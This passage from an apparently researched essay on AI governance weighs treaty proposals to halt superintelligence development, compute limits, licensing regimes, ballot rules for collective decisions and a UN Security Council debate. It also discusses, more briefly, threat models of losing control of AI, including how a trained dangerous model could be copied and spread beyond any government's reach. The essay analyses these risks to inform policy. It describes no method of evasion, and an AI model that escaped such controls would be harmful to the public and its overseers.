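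Better methods would make that gap more dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 14 in six years, fewer than the treaty lets people keep unmonitored. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is unavoidable here. Inspectors would interview researchers, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of them have the necessary skills.

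Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a government kept working towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then try other ways of disrupting the work. The halt could end once researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, had a years-long record of solving problems and agreed on which methods work.

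*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder system, modelled on the rules for nuclear energy. Governments would first require a risk assessment before each very large training run, and might later require approval. An international agency would check that each country enforced its rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Governments might accept this system more readily because it would license development instead of stopping it. But an official would have to decide whether each training run was safe, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to judge that.

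Governments discussed this at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman told them, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and both he and Amodei asked for safeguards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that the job could not be left to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador warned against countries forming cliques in technology and said each should be free to choose its own AI. The treaty depends most on the United States, which had rejected its central idea, and China, which was arguing about access.

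### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports developing it. More than 50,000 people signed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Under these conditions, people who want to build superintelligence would have to make the case to both scientists and the public. The statement does not specify how to measure scientific consensus or public support, or who would declare that the conditions had been met.

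To judge whether the scientific condition has been met, a government could survey researchers. But many AI researchers work for companies that would profit if the prohibition ended, and scientists can agree and still be wrong. The track record that Scher and colleagues want is a better test. For example, researchers could publish predictions of how each larger model would behave, and an independent body could check them before anyone trained the next model. If the predictions kept failing, the government should give little weight to a majority in a survey. Some scientists will probably always object, so the prohibition might never end if ending it required unanimity.

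A poll alone is poor evidence of strong public buy-in, since support for a ban was 63 percent or 21 percent depending on the alternative offered. A citizens' assembly could hear the evidence and an elected legislature could then vote, which would show buy-in within one country. Nobody has a procedure for measuring buy-in among the world's eight billion people, many of whom cannot vote freely.

### A vote with more than two answers

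Asking people only whether to build superintelligence may also be too crude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, and rejects the idea that the chance of disaster is fixed. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats every stage from development to deployment as a possible subject for collective decisions. A ballot could therefore offer several ways of building superintelligence, along with the option not to build it.

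*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) develops rules for such a ballot. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The rules exclude options that society should not consent to, and officials choose among the rest. The paper does not discuss the decision to build AI, but an invented vote among ten people shows how its rules would apply.

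| Option | Six cautious voters | Four keen voters | Voters who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 1st, acceptable | 4th, unacceptable | 6 |
| Pause until tests improve | 2nd, acceptable | 3rd, unacceptable | 6 |
| Building under licence | 3rd, acceptable | 2nd, acceptable | 10 |
| Building without limits | 4th, unacceptable | 1st, acceptable | 4 |

- **Sufficient support.** Enough voters must accept an option. If the threshold is a majority, building without limits fails with four votes out of ten.
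- **Minority protection.** A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all of them rank enough of the other options above it. The four keen voters are 40 percent of the electorate, so they must rank more than 60 percent of the options above the one they want to block. They rank three of the four options, or 75 percent, above the permanent ban. They can therefore block it, although six voters accept it. They rank only half the options above the pause, so it survives.
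- **A decisively better alternative.** If everyone accepts some option, any option that somebody rejects is excluded. Everyone accepts building under licence, so the pause is out.

Building under licence is the only option left. If the cautious voters had found licences unacceptable and the keen voters had found a pause acceptable, the same rules would have left only the pause.

Dong and colleagues prefer a stricter form of minority protection, which compares the number of objectors with the number of voters who accept the option. Under this rule, four objectors against six supporters could block the pause as well.

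The rules would protect the outvoted 40 percent that Häggström's critics worried about, but not a small minority. With four options, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block any option under the simpler rule, because each voter can rank at most three options above it. If a tenth of voters regarded any building as an unacceptable risk, they could not veto it.

Whoever writes the ballot also has a lot of power. Suppose the organisers split the permanent ban into two options, one enforced by fines and the other by prison sentences, and the keen voters like the prison version least. They would now rank three of the five options above the ban with fines. That is exactly 60 percent, which is no longer enough to block it. The ban with fines would still lose to building under licence, but only because everyone accepts licences.

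Real votes suggest that protecting minorities would matter. Dong and colleagues looked at 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question. In 50 of them, majority approval allowed at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under the simpler rule.

### If rivals continue

How much China would gain from an American halt depends on how far ahead the United States is. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company could catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks catching up would take about a year, because Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models and methods. The US government could slow development during that year and speed it up again if China was about to overtake. American companies are also bad at protecting their models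 from foreign spies, so developing AI faster might just give China more to steal.

This makes a short slowdown look feasible, but whether it would be enough depends on how long the safety research takes. The United States can provide one year for that research on its own, but ten years would require a treaty. Amodei has called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if the talks failed.

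### State power, lost benefits and halts that never end

Governments would need new powers to enforce a halt, such as tracking researchers and inspecting computers. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse these powers, but they argue that without a halt, one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom. That argument is persuasive only if someone could control a superintelligence. If nobody could, the comparison is between a surveillance state and a catastrophe, and people who doubt the catastrophe will still object to the surveillance.

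Recent evidence supports them. Nolan reported that in the two months before the employees' statement, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks. The AI Futures Project would limit such favouritism by giving every company the same fixed shares of computing power. Subjective risk assessment is its most accurate option but also the easiest to abuse, because an official could use it to punish a company.

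The benefits of AI are another reason not to halt. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Both the AI Futures Project's pause and the proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models, and the treaty would also allow specialised systems for medicine, but these exceptions would not help a patient whose cure depended on a more capable general model.

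The treaty might also last for decades. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A halt that ends only when alignment is solved could easily become permanent, particularly if leaders add conditions about unemployment and the concentration of power, as the proposal would allow. Officials spent more than 14 months on a policy on virus research that was due in 120 days, even though they didn't have to negotiate with a rival power.

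An expiry date would guard against this, but it also has dangers. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power would build up during a long halt, so development could become extremely fast if the treaty collapsed. The council could instead review the halt on fixed dates and let companies resume in small steps, raising the training limit each time. If the first step went badly, the council could restore the halt.

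### Does AI need its own democratic control?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from development and design to deployment. He thinks the case for wider participation is weak, and would leave these decisions largely to existing political institutions. A new assembly for every AI decision would also add bureaucracy. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues respond to sceptics in general in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025). They argue that eight common arguments against democratic control are plausible at first glance but mistaken.

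Himmelreich's argument works well for most decisions about AI. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays already answers to regulators and courts, and would gain little from a citizens' panel. The argument is less convincing for superintelligence, because no existing institution answers to everyone who would bear the risk. It also doesn't rule out a development ban, because Parliament and Congress already exist and could pass the bills before them without a new form of democracy. An assembly would be most useful for advising them on what to put in those bills.

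### How governments could lose the choice

Any of these deciders could put off the decision, and a government may hope to wait for clearer evidence. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether the government could still stop development once that evidence arrived. Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty proposal, lists 15 developments that could prevent it from doing so and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

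| Could governments undo it? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Yes | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections |
| With difficulty | Chips spread too widely to track; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost certainly not | Better training methods become known; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

Such a model is harder to control once it has been trained, because running it takes far less hardware than training it. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival state that no copy remained. Governments that acted before training would have to watch a limited number of large data centres, while those that acted afterwards might have to watch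 every small cluster that could run a copy.

Better methods could also undermine a treaty more quickly than Scher and colleagues assume. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At the highest rate, a job that now needs 10,000 chips would need about three after two years.

Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and governments might pass it without noticing. Barnett therefore recommends preparing now, without yet stopping anyone from building more powerful AI. Governments would find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would steer small users towards renting computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. Companies would have to report what their models can do, and the United States and China would begin to exchange information.

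The argument for acting before the evidence is clear could justify almost any precaution, but these measures are fairly cheap, and most would be useful even to a government that only wanted to enforce export controls. People who distrust the state have reason to object, because a government that can locate every large group of chips can use that knowledge for other purposes. The case for acting early is strongest where the loss from waiting would be hardest to reverse. A government can start requiring reports from companies next year, but it can't easily find chips that smugglers have already scattered.
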